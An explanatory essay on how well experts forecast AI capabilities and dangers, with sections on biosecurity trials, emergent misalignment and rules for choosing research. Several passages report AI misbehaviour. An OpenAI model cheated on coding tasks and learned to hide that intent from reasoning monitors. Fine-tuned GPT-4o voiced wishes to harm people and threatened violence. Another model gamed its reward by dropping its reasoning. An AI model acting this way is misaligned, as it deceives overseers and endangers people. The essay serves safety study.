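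Karnofsky wants to pair each ability with the hardest test that researchers could realistically run. For biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task of equal difficulty. For AI research, testers would give a model whole projects and measure how much faster the work goes.

Passing such a test would confirm the predicted ability, but not the predicted harm. The warning would come true only if progress accelerated well beyond what extra computing power and staff can explain, and serious damage followed because safeguards had fallen behind. The best evidence against it would be several years in which AI did nearly all the research but progress stayed close to its earlier trend, perhaps because experiments need scarce computing power. If progress accelerated but safety work kept pace, only the forecast of speed would have come true.

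The other warning is about models whose reasoning people cannot read. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, so a person or another model can check it for signs of bad intentions. In July 2025 about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, led by Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this ability to check could be lost. Further training might make the written reasoning less faithful or harder to follow, and new designs might let models reason in numbers without writing anything down.

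An OpenAI experiment published that March gives some support to the concern. A model in training wrote openly about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. When the researchers penalised it for such thoughts, it learned to hide them and went on cheating. This shows that training can make written reasoning misleading, but the cheating did no serious harm.

The warning would prove correct if a model with hidden or unreadable reasoning did serious damage that monitors missed, and good evidence showed that readable reasoning would have exposed the plan. It would look like a false alarm if companies widely adopted such models and caught just as much misbehaviour in other ways, such as by watching what the models do or examining their internal activity. If companies heed the warning and keep their models' reasoning readable, nobody will find out whether it was correct.

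## How accurate are experts when their forecasts can be scored?

Most of the published warnings about AI gave no probability and no date, so no one can measure how accurate they were. Forecasts that state a probability are easier to judge. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and someone who gave it 10% scores 0.81. Lower scores are better. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can get 0.25 by saying 50% every time, so a score above 0.25 is worse than an uninformed forecaster's.

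Much of the evidence from scored forecasts about AI and its dangers comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and from *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts.

### A virology test

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how language models might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk in 2028 at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests the ability to work out why an experiment has failed.

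In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median forecast was therefore at least five years too late. AI had probably also reached another of the study's 13 thresholds, one for long written answers about biological threats.

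Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But they presumably lacked a good sense of how fast language models were improving.

They also judged how well precautions would work. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, they put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25%. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Nobody can score these estimates yet, because they depend on a situation that has not arisen.

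### Novices in a laboratory

Passing a written test does not show that a model can help someone do the work. Active Site, a nonprofit, tested whether models help in a randomised trial of 153 novices. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, with all the necessary materials but few instructions. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and using human cells to produce a virus that is not known to cause disease. One group could use the internet. The other could also use several language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The difference in success between the groups is the *uplift* from access to AI.

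In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict, before the results were in, what share of each group in the study would complete all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
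| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. Nearly everyone expected AI to help, and on this measure it did not.

The percentages correspond to about five successes in the internet group and four in the AI group, so few that chance could have changed the results considerably. A rough calculation gives a plausible range of 3% to 14% for the internet group's underlying success rate and 2% to 13% for the AI group's. The 12% forecast for the internet group is therefore compatible with the data, but the 27% forecast for the AI group was clearly too high. The trial could also have missed a modest benefit from AI.

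The table's ranking of the forecasters is likely right, but it is less certain than it looks. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, although the virologists' forecast for the AI group came fairly close to significance (p = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples.

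The virologists' biggest mistake was overestimating how well novices would do without AI. They expected 30% to succeed, more than four times the actual figure, perhaps because people who have grown cells for years forget how easily beginners make mistakes that kill them. The virologists expected AI to add about ten percentage points, and the superforecasters expected it to add about eight.

### Why the errors went in opposite directions

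One group of forecasters expected AI to take longer than it did to match virologists on a test, and another expected it to help novices in a trial more than it did. These errors don't contradict each other, because the test and the trial measured different things.

On the test, a model answers a problem that has been described to it. In a laboratory, the novice must notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough for the model to help, recognise a bad answer, and carry out a good one by hand. A better model improves the advice but does little for the novice's manual skill or judgment. Biologists call the skill that people gain only by doing such work *tacit knowledge*, and experts had long disagreed about how much it matters.

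The trial also counted only people who completed all three tasks, which makes success rare. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance of completing each task, independent of the others. The chance of completing all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. If AI raised the chance for each task to 50%, the chance of completing all three would still be only 12.5%. A forecaster who thinks about one task at a time will easily guess too high.

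Timing may also have contributed. Active Site approached the institute in August 2025, after o3 had matched the virologists. Forecasters who had just seen AI do better than predicted on a test may have expected more of it in the laboratory.

### From laboratory skill to an epidemic

The forecasters in the second study also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Their median was again 0.3%. Experts in the first study had said the risk would be five times as high if AI matched the top virologists, which it had done by the time the second group answered. The comparison is loose because the panels and the exact definitions of an outbreak differed, but it suggests that AI matching the virologists alarmed people less after it happened than when they imagined it.

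Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they would put the risk at 0.7%, so they thought a fivefold increase in novices' success would roughly double the risk. That is reasonable because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught.

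The forecasters disagreed enormously about the risk itself. A quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times higher. The 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results (ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts) also disagreed widely, though their median estimate of 0.18% was somewhat lower than that of the rest. Estimates moved closer together after everyone had seen the results and each other's forecasts, which may be because they had better evidence or because they copied one another.

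They expect a slow rise, with a median forecast for the AI group of 7% if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models and 11% in 2030.

### Forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's largest scored exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, began in 2022. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters predicted AI, climate, nuclear and biological risks, and tried to change each other's minds. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

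| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Actual score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Actual score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The experts' forecast of 8.6% scores only slightly better, at 0.84.

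The superforecasters were therefore worse than experts on AI progress in this tournament and probably better on the laboratory trial. One explanation for both results is that superforecasters tended to give lower numbers, perhaps because most dramatic changes don't happen. This habit helps when the outcome is undramatic, as in the trial, and hurts when a technology improves unusually fast. Their record is therefore a poor guide to which of these cases a new hazard will resemble.

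Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not occur, and always predicting no disaster scores well until one happens.

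Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend. Institutions that now rely on one or two reviewers could benefit from combining more forecasts in this way.

The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-term questions and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. So we can't use forecasters' records on short-term questions to decide whom to believe about AI causing a catastrophe.

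### The expert panel on AI

Since 2025 the institute has also run a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous open problems in mathematics, each with a prize of $1 million. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*

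The panel was right that this was more likely than not. But a 60% chance of success over the 15 years to 2040 is only about 6% a year if the yearly chance is constant. The experts presumably thought success was less likely in the early years than in the later ones, so the speed must have surprised most of them.

A second question concerned METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest horizon at 80% success would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. Most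 of the predicted increase had therefore already occurred.

These two questions are a small part of what the panel has forecast, and both are about AI abilities that are advancing quickly. Still, between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI will change society by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much.

### Forecasts of danger ratings

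A survey by the website AI Digest came closer to scoring forecasts of danger. It asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to predict the year ahead. Most had followed the site's newsletter or social media posts, and most of those who worked on AI had five years of experience or less. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. If anything, one would expect such people to overestimate danger.

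Forecasters predicted most test scores well, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, they expected 62% and the best model reached 82%. Some forecasters had guessed that companies would avoid publishing high scores in such a sensitive area.

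The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were.

| Type of risk | Change in OpenAI's rating | Median probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Models acting on their own | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

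The average Brier score for the three resolved questions is 0.26, about what a person would get by answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to measure skill, especially since a year of fast AI progress could raise all the ratings together. The largest error was on the weapons question, where many forecasters doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help.

Forecasters appear to have underestimated biological danger for 2025 when judged by OpenAI's rating, but overestimated it when judged by how well novices did in the laboratory trial. Both results can be right, because the rating covered people with some basic training and later models than the trial used. But the rating is a company's judgment about its own product, so predicting it correctly is not the same as predicting harm.

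### Which of two ideas will work?

All these forecasts concern AI as a whole or finished models. Someone assessing a research project has to start with the narrower question of whether the idea will work at all.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested forecasts on pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways to jailbreak a model. Forecasters predicted which idea would do better on a set of benchmarks, and the team scored their answers against the published results. The team recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 pairs. The researchers had written about 19 papers on average, and 68% had published on the topic they judged.

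The majority vote of each panel was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than tossing a coin. Even when the team kept only the most accurate researcher on each topic, chosen after seeing the answers, accuracy was 60%.

Researchers also agreed with their panel's majority only slightly more often than they would have by chance. They voted with it 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at a large conference. Five people voting by coin toss would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote helps decide it.

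Researchers may have some foresight that the experiment failed to detect. With only 45 pairs, researchers with a true accuracy of 60% could easily score near 50%. The pairs were unusually hard, and the researchers spent only about nine minutes on each, far less than they would spend choosing a project. Somebody had also thought every idea worth testing, so the experiment did not measure whether researchers can recognise hopeless ones.

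The team trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers. It was right for 64.4% of the same 45 pairs. Its test was harder because the team asked about each pair twice, reversing the order of the ideas the second time, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, it was right for 77%. It also scored 63.6% on unpublished projects, which it could not have read about.

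Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got similar results from a much smaller model. The model was right on 77.1% of their own test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. The version that did best on the earlier team's pairs was right on 67.5% of them. They did not test any people, so their study provides no evidence about human experts.

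The reasons given for the predictions, which a reviewer would also want, were less reliable. When Mule and colleagues rewarded one version for correct predictions and the proper format, it stopped giving reasoning and still received the reward. After they penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences. Another version sometimes chose an idea for being "more recent", though the descriptions contained no dates.

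### Why success and danger need different forecasts

Predicting which idea will work is only the first step in predicting danger. The two predictions are closest for something like a jailbreak, where the better method is by definition the better attack. In most research, a forecaster can know that a method will work without knowing how dangerous it will be. For example, a forecaster in 2017 might have correctly predicted that training on human feedback would work, and still have had no idea whether it would speed up AI by days or months.

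In these experiments, exactly one of the two ideas wins, so half of the ideas being compared are winners. Dangerous research directions are probably much rarer than that, so forecasters with the same skill would raise many false alarms. Benchmark results also arrive quickly and in large numbers, so a team can train a model on thousands of them, but nobody has a record of thousands of research directions whose harms are known.

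### A result that surprised the experts

Some hazards appear as unexpected experimental results, as with mousepox. The best-known recent example in AI is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to do something harmful in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported it in 2025. They trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without mentioning the flaws. When asked about unrelated matters, the model sometimes said it wanted to harm people or take over the world, while a version trained on secure code did not.

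Evans told 80,000 Hours that the team did "a little survey" before revealing the result, asking people to predict it, and that respondents did not expect it. Evans also knew of no earlier theory that had predicted this kind of generalisation. Such an informal survey shows that the result was a surprise, but not how big a surprise or who came closest. The paper's abstract, reproduced in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research Agenda*, calls for a science of alignment that can predict when training will have such effects.

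Later work disputes how large and how general the effect is. The original paper's most striking figure, a misaligned answer 20% of the time, came from eight questions the team had selected because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with a broader test. In one case they asked a different model to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, its answer was that it would end the friendship. After training on insecure code, its answer was that it would threaten the person with a gun.

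But only two of the 12 open-weight models they tested showed the effect consistently, and both were very large. The damage also came late in training, so stopping early usually prevented it, and by then the models had learned 93% of the task on average. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the effect is avoidable. However, developers have to know about the problem to avoid it this way.

Other results make the measurements themselves look fragile:

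- **Harmless data.** *Position* (2026) reports that training on harmless but unusual preferences, such as tastes in art, gave misalignment rates of about 5%. That is close to the 4% another team had found with insecure code.
- **Length of answers.** Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained one model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to cure it, and it then resisted further bad training. This pattern largely disappeared once the safe answers were as short as the risky ones.
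- **Choice of measure.** *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open-weight models and found large differences between them, but no clear link with size. It argues that a single rate hides which behaviours have changed.

The finding about harmless data could mean that the danger is wider than anyone thought, since innocent training can trigger it, or that part of the measured effect occurs whenever unusual training disturbs a model. Either way, the experts' failure is hard to score exactly, because the correct forecast depended on the model. Someone who predicted that GPT-4o would start to express violent wishes would have been right, but so would someone who predicted that training on insecure code would have no consistent effect of this kind on ten of those 12 open-weight models.

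### Can AI make the forecasts?

AI systems have become good at general forecasting. The forecasting site Metaculus scores a team of its ten best bots against a team of ten professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they then trailed by 0.26 points, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

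The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 with a different set of questions.

These comparisons were designed to measure general forecasting, not whether AI can recognise dangerous research. A typical Metaculus question, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in the next quarter, has plenty of past data and a clear answer within months, while a question about a new research direction usually has neither.

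*Forecasting Scientific Progress with AI* describes a closer test, based on 4,760 real events in eight scientific disciplines. Six leading models could often identify a plausible way for an advance to happen, but they were near chance at predicting whether it would. They were also overconfident. Like the human experts who expected AI to match virologists only after 2030, they tended to predict advances later than they came.

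A fair test of how well language models predict research hazards would be hard to build. Famous cases such as fission and recombinant DNA can't be used, because their outcomes are in every model's training data. The test would need research that began after the model's training data stopped, and someone would then have to wait, perhaps for years, to learn whether that research did any harm.

### Which parts of a hazard judgment have scores?

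Researchers have scored the four parts of a danger claim (success, harm, timing and counterfactual effect) very unevenly.

Forecasts of whether research will succeed have been studied the most. Experts did no better than chance at picking the more successful of two ideas when the pair was hard to judge, and they mostly expected advances in AI as a whole to come later than they did. Expecting advances too late is the more dangerous error, because people who expect an ability after 2030 will not have safeguards ready in 2025.

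Forecasts bearing on the claim that success enables harm have been scored only on steps that come before any harm. The laboratory trial tested whether AI helped novices with some of the tasks an attacker would need, and the survey on OpenAI's ratings tested whether people could predict a company's opinion. The estimates of an actual epidemic in 2028 can be scored in about two years, but the result will do little to show which forecasters were more accurate. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. Their estimates imply a 97% and an 86% chance, respectively, of ten years without an epidemic, so even ten such years would only slightly favour the first forecaster.

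Several studies have checked forecasts of when AI would gain an ability, but none of them has checked a dated forecast of serious harm either.

None of these studies scored a forecast of what would have happened anyway, even though the argument over RLHF depends on such forecasts. Some of them could be tested fairly easily. When a company or laboratory withholds a model or result, forecasters could predict how soon someone else will match it, and the answer is usually known within a year or two. Howard's 2019 estimate of how soon others could reproduce GPT-2 was an informal example. This test works only if rivals are already trying to match the work, so it can't be used for abandoned directions such as mirror life.

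## How should research be chosen when its dangers are hard to foresee?

Researchers, funders and companies have to choose what to work on without knowing how far to trust a warning of harm. Suppose a project would bring a benefit B and, with probability p, a harm H measured in the same units. On average it does more harm than good when

pH > B,

and anyone who wants the best average result should then stop it. In the opening example, a flagged direction had a 14% chance of being dangerous, so stopping it makes sense only if the possible harm is more than about 7 times the benefit (1 / 0.14 ≈ 7.1). For a direction picked at random, with a 2% chance, the harm would have to be more than 50 times the benefit. For one that the reviewers had passed, it would have to be more than 200 times.

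The probability of harm, p, is hard to estimate. The forecasters in the laboratory trial differed at least 200-fold on the risk of a human-caused epidemic. If two reviewers differed that much about one project, with estimates of 1% and 0.005%, the rule would have the first stop it if the harm exceeded 100 times the benefit, and the second only if the harm exceeded 20,000 times the benefit.

### Waiting, and what rivals do

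There are choices besides stopping for good and going ahead regardless. The table compares four options using invented numbers: a benefit of 10, a possible harm of 100 and a 14% chance of that harm.

| Choice | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead regardless | 10 − 0.14 × 100 | −4 |
| Stop for good | – | 0 |
| Wait, lose a tenth of the benefit, and go ahead only if the project turns out to be safe | 0.86 × 9 | +7.7 |
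| Go ahead, but stop after a tenth of the harm if harm appears | 0.86 × 10 − 0.14 × 10 | +7.2 |

The fourth choice works only if the harm arrives gradually and people can halt it, so it can't be used for a self-copying mirror bacterium that has escaped or an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Irreversible harm makes waiting more valuable, sometimes even when the project looks good. If the benefit were 20 instead of 10, going ahead regardless would give +6 on average, but waiting would give +15.5.

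Waiting helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime, so a pause is less useful if it prevents people from gathering evidence about whether it is needed. After Asilomar, for example, some of the restricted experiments could have shown whether the restrictions were necessary.

If there is a 90% chance that a rival would do the same work at the same time, stopping prevents only a tenth of the expected harm and gives up only a tenth of the benefit. The average loss from going ahead shrinks from 4 to 0.4, but it is still a loss. The rival's work can justify going ahead only if stopping would do some further harm, such as leaving the field to less careful people.

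Dario Amodei makes this kind of argument for Anthropic, in a reply to a critic that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei thinks a company can raise safety standards across the industry far more effectively if it is at the frontier. That may be true, but every company can tell itself that it is the careful one. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, advise researchers deciding whether to publish to ignore the chance that someone else will publish anyway. They should ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This question is good for setting a norm but less helpful to a single laboratory that expects the others to ignore the norm.

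### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten groups could each carry out a harmful project, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. When any group can act alone, the most optimistic one determines whether the project goes ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

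In their model, each group estimates a project's value with some random error and proceeds if its estimate is positive. If the project's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single group would wrongly proceed about 16% of the time. With four groups, the chance that at least one proceeds is about half. This can happen even if no group is selfish or biased.

Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have released rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, did, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Another example is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that fission might lead to a bomb and at first resolved to tell nobody. After war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. Bostrom and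 his co-authors think it is perhaps too soon to say whether that was a mistake.

The 65% figure is probably too high for a real field, because groups that read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten groups always erred together, the chance would remain 10%. But a field that relies on shared opinions to avoid the curse loses the benefit of independent checks.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgment suggests, and they describe several ways to do this:

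- **Talking first.** The groups can share their evidence and reasoning. This takes time, the groups may not know who the others are, and the evidence may itself be too dangerous to share. People also often still disagree afterwards.
- **Discounting one's own estimate.** A group can assume that it is the most optimistic and demand a better result before acting. In one version of the model, the estimated value should exceed 0.54 if two groups could act and 1 if four could. This needs no communication, but each group must have some idea of how many others there are.
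- **Deferring to the group.** The groups can agree to follow a joint decision, such as a vote, even when they think it is wrong.

Even a weak form of deference helps a good deal. In the example with ten groups, requiring a second group to agree before anyone proceeds would reduce the chance of a wrong decision from 65% to 26%, and requiring a third would reduce it to 7%. But good projects would need the same support, so these rules could block some of them too. If each group recognised a good project only 60% of the time, a rule requiring six votes out of ten would block more than a third of good projects.

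The unilateralist's curse can also stop good projects when any one party can block them. If ten reviewers each have a veto, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a good project dangerous, they will block it about 65% of the time.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does not clearly support conformity. Much progress has come from people who acted when most of their contemporaries disapproved. This is a strong objection to applying the principle to ordinary research, where other people can correct or abandon a bad idea. The objection is weaker for releases that nobody can undo.

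### Prohibiting listed directions

A ban stops the most optimistic laboratory from deciding for everyone whether to pursue the research. It works best when the danger is extreme and little useful work would be lost, as with mirror organisms. The main objection is that somebody must recognise the danger early enough to ban the research in time. In AI, dangerous abilities often come from ordinary work, as Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking did.

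Governments have hardly tried this rule on AI research. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, but exempts systems developed solely for scientific research.

The field's closest thing to a ban is an informal norm against training models on how good their written reasoning looks, because this may teach them to hide bad intentions. The norm has not held. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, that Anthropic disclosed exposing its models' reasoning to this kind of pressure "quite a lot".

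A very broad ban needs less foresight. If the leading companies stopped improving their algorithms, as Paul Christiano has called for, nobody would need to know which improvement would be dangerous. But stopping would also give up the benefits of all the improvements.

### Reviewing case by case

Case-by-case review works best when the danger depends on a project's details. Its main weakness is that reviewers see only what people send them, and in AI they usually see it after the experiments are over. Review has worked poorly at AI conferences, where reviewers raised ethics flags inconsistently and the flags seldom led authors to change their methods.

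Funders could review proposals before the work begins, as the US government does for pathogen research. A panel that averages its members' estimates of danger should do better than one that lets its most or least worried member decide. Bostrom and colleagues note that the average of many independent estimates tends to be close to the truth, while the highest estimate tends to be too high, and more so in a larger group.

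### Restricting publication

In a 2011 paper, Nick Bostrom defined an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The information might be detailed data, such as the genome of a deadly virus, or just an idea, such as that of a fission bomb. Drawing attention to something already public can also be a hazard.

These differences affect what secrecy can achieve. The US biosecurity board first advised printing the bird flu papers' conclusions without the details, which would have protected the data but not the idea. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it kept the model private but drew attention to its possible misuse.

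Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. The attackers it helps most are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. It helps defenders if a good defence exists and is easy to spread.

Software flaws usually pass this test, because a programmer can often write a fix within weeks and millions of computers install it automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only full remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Some viruses are harder still, because nobody has made a vaccine against them.

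AI researchers borrowed many of their arguments about openness from software security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI for holding back GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a model, he wrote that the dangers were a reason for more openness, because researchers needed access to build defences. Shevlane and Dafoe think openness probably improves security less in AI than in software, because AI misuse often has no equivalent of a software fix. For example, no update can make millions of readers immune to convincing fake text.

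The argument for openness has weakened even for software. When AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, as it did in Anthropic's scans of free software, publication helps defenders only if they have time to act.

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, announced one of the strictest policies, under which it would keep most new results to itself unless it had a specific reason to release them. One aim was to let its researchers follow an idea without first worrying whether they could safely share it. Two years later MIRI said the research had largely failed. Outsiders cannot tell whether the secrecy prevented any harm, and they had little chance to spot mistakes or build on the work. In 2022 Conjecture, the London start-up that criticised research on human feedback, introduced a policy that classed its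 information as secret, private or public.

Partial measures have fewer drawbacks than withholding the research entirely. A researcher can publish results without code, or code without the trained model, and can prepare defensive tools before publishing. However, Shevlane and Dafoe warn that even a paper without code often leads others to build tools that are easier to use.

### Favouring safety over capability

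One rule is to choose the project that does the most for safety relative to how much it advances AI's general abilities. The rule works best where separate tests can measure safety and general abilities, as with some work on resisting attacks. The main objection is that safety research can also advance general abilities, an effect that is hard to predict and easy for authors to play down. In practice, the rule has led mainly to voluntary checklists that authors fill in themselves.

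Funders weighing the benefits of research against its dangers have some help with the benefits. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security from 1 to 5 on whether solving the area's problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and on whether $10 million over two years would bring clear progress. They multiplied the two average ratings to give each area a score out of 25.

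| Area | Importance | Ease of progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, awareness of being tested, and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Tests for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

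The ranking is only a rough guide. Of the 515 experts invited, 53 took part, and four of the five areas in the table received three or four ratings on each question. The two questions also left out spillover. In the top-ranked area, for example, knowing which abilities appear at which model size would help people prepare for dangerous ones, but it would also help a company decide which model to build next.

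### Testing and stopping at thresholds

The last rule lets work proceed but requires tests at set points and a halt if a model crosses an agreed threshold. Karnofsky calls this an "if-then commitment". If a model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer must have certain safeguards ready or delay the model. He would reserve these commitments for abilities that could plausibly lead to a catastrophe costing tens of billions of dollars or more, and for safeguards that take a long time to prepare, such as protecting a model from theft by a determined attacker. If a safeguard is quick and cheap, he thinks a company should adopt it as soon as the risk seems plausible.

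At best, the rule requires people only to recognise a dangerous ability when it appears, without having to predict which research will produce it. This is close to David Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions whose mistakes are discovered quickly.

The main objection to these tests is that they may miss a dangerous ability or come after the harm. An easy test is reassuring only while models fail it. Once a model passes, the company needs a harder test or has to assume the danger may be real. The early thresholds were also vague. In December 2024 OpenAI's policy referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons and Google's to "significantly enabling a non-expert". The old US rules on pathogens were similarly vague, relying on what an official "reasonably anticipated".

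Three companies had published fairly detailed policies by then, and sixteen had said they would write one. Under Anthropic's current policy, for example, the company publishes a long report on the risks of its models, and outside evaluators review parts of it.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the second of these reports, which covers February to July. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but less confidently, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. It also disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that it had not noticed for eleven months.

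Developers can change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that the latest version of its policy drops the company's promise to slow or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defends the changes as necessary flexibility. Some flexibility is sensible, because the first thresholds were educated guesses. But without a promise to stop, the policy mainly commits Anthropic to measuring and reporting risk.

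### METR's reviews

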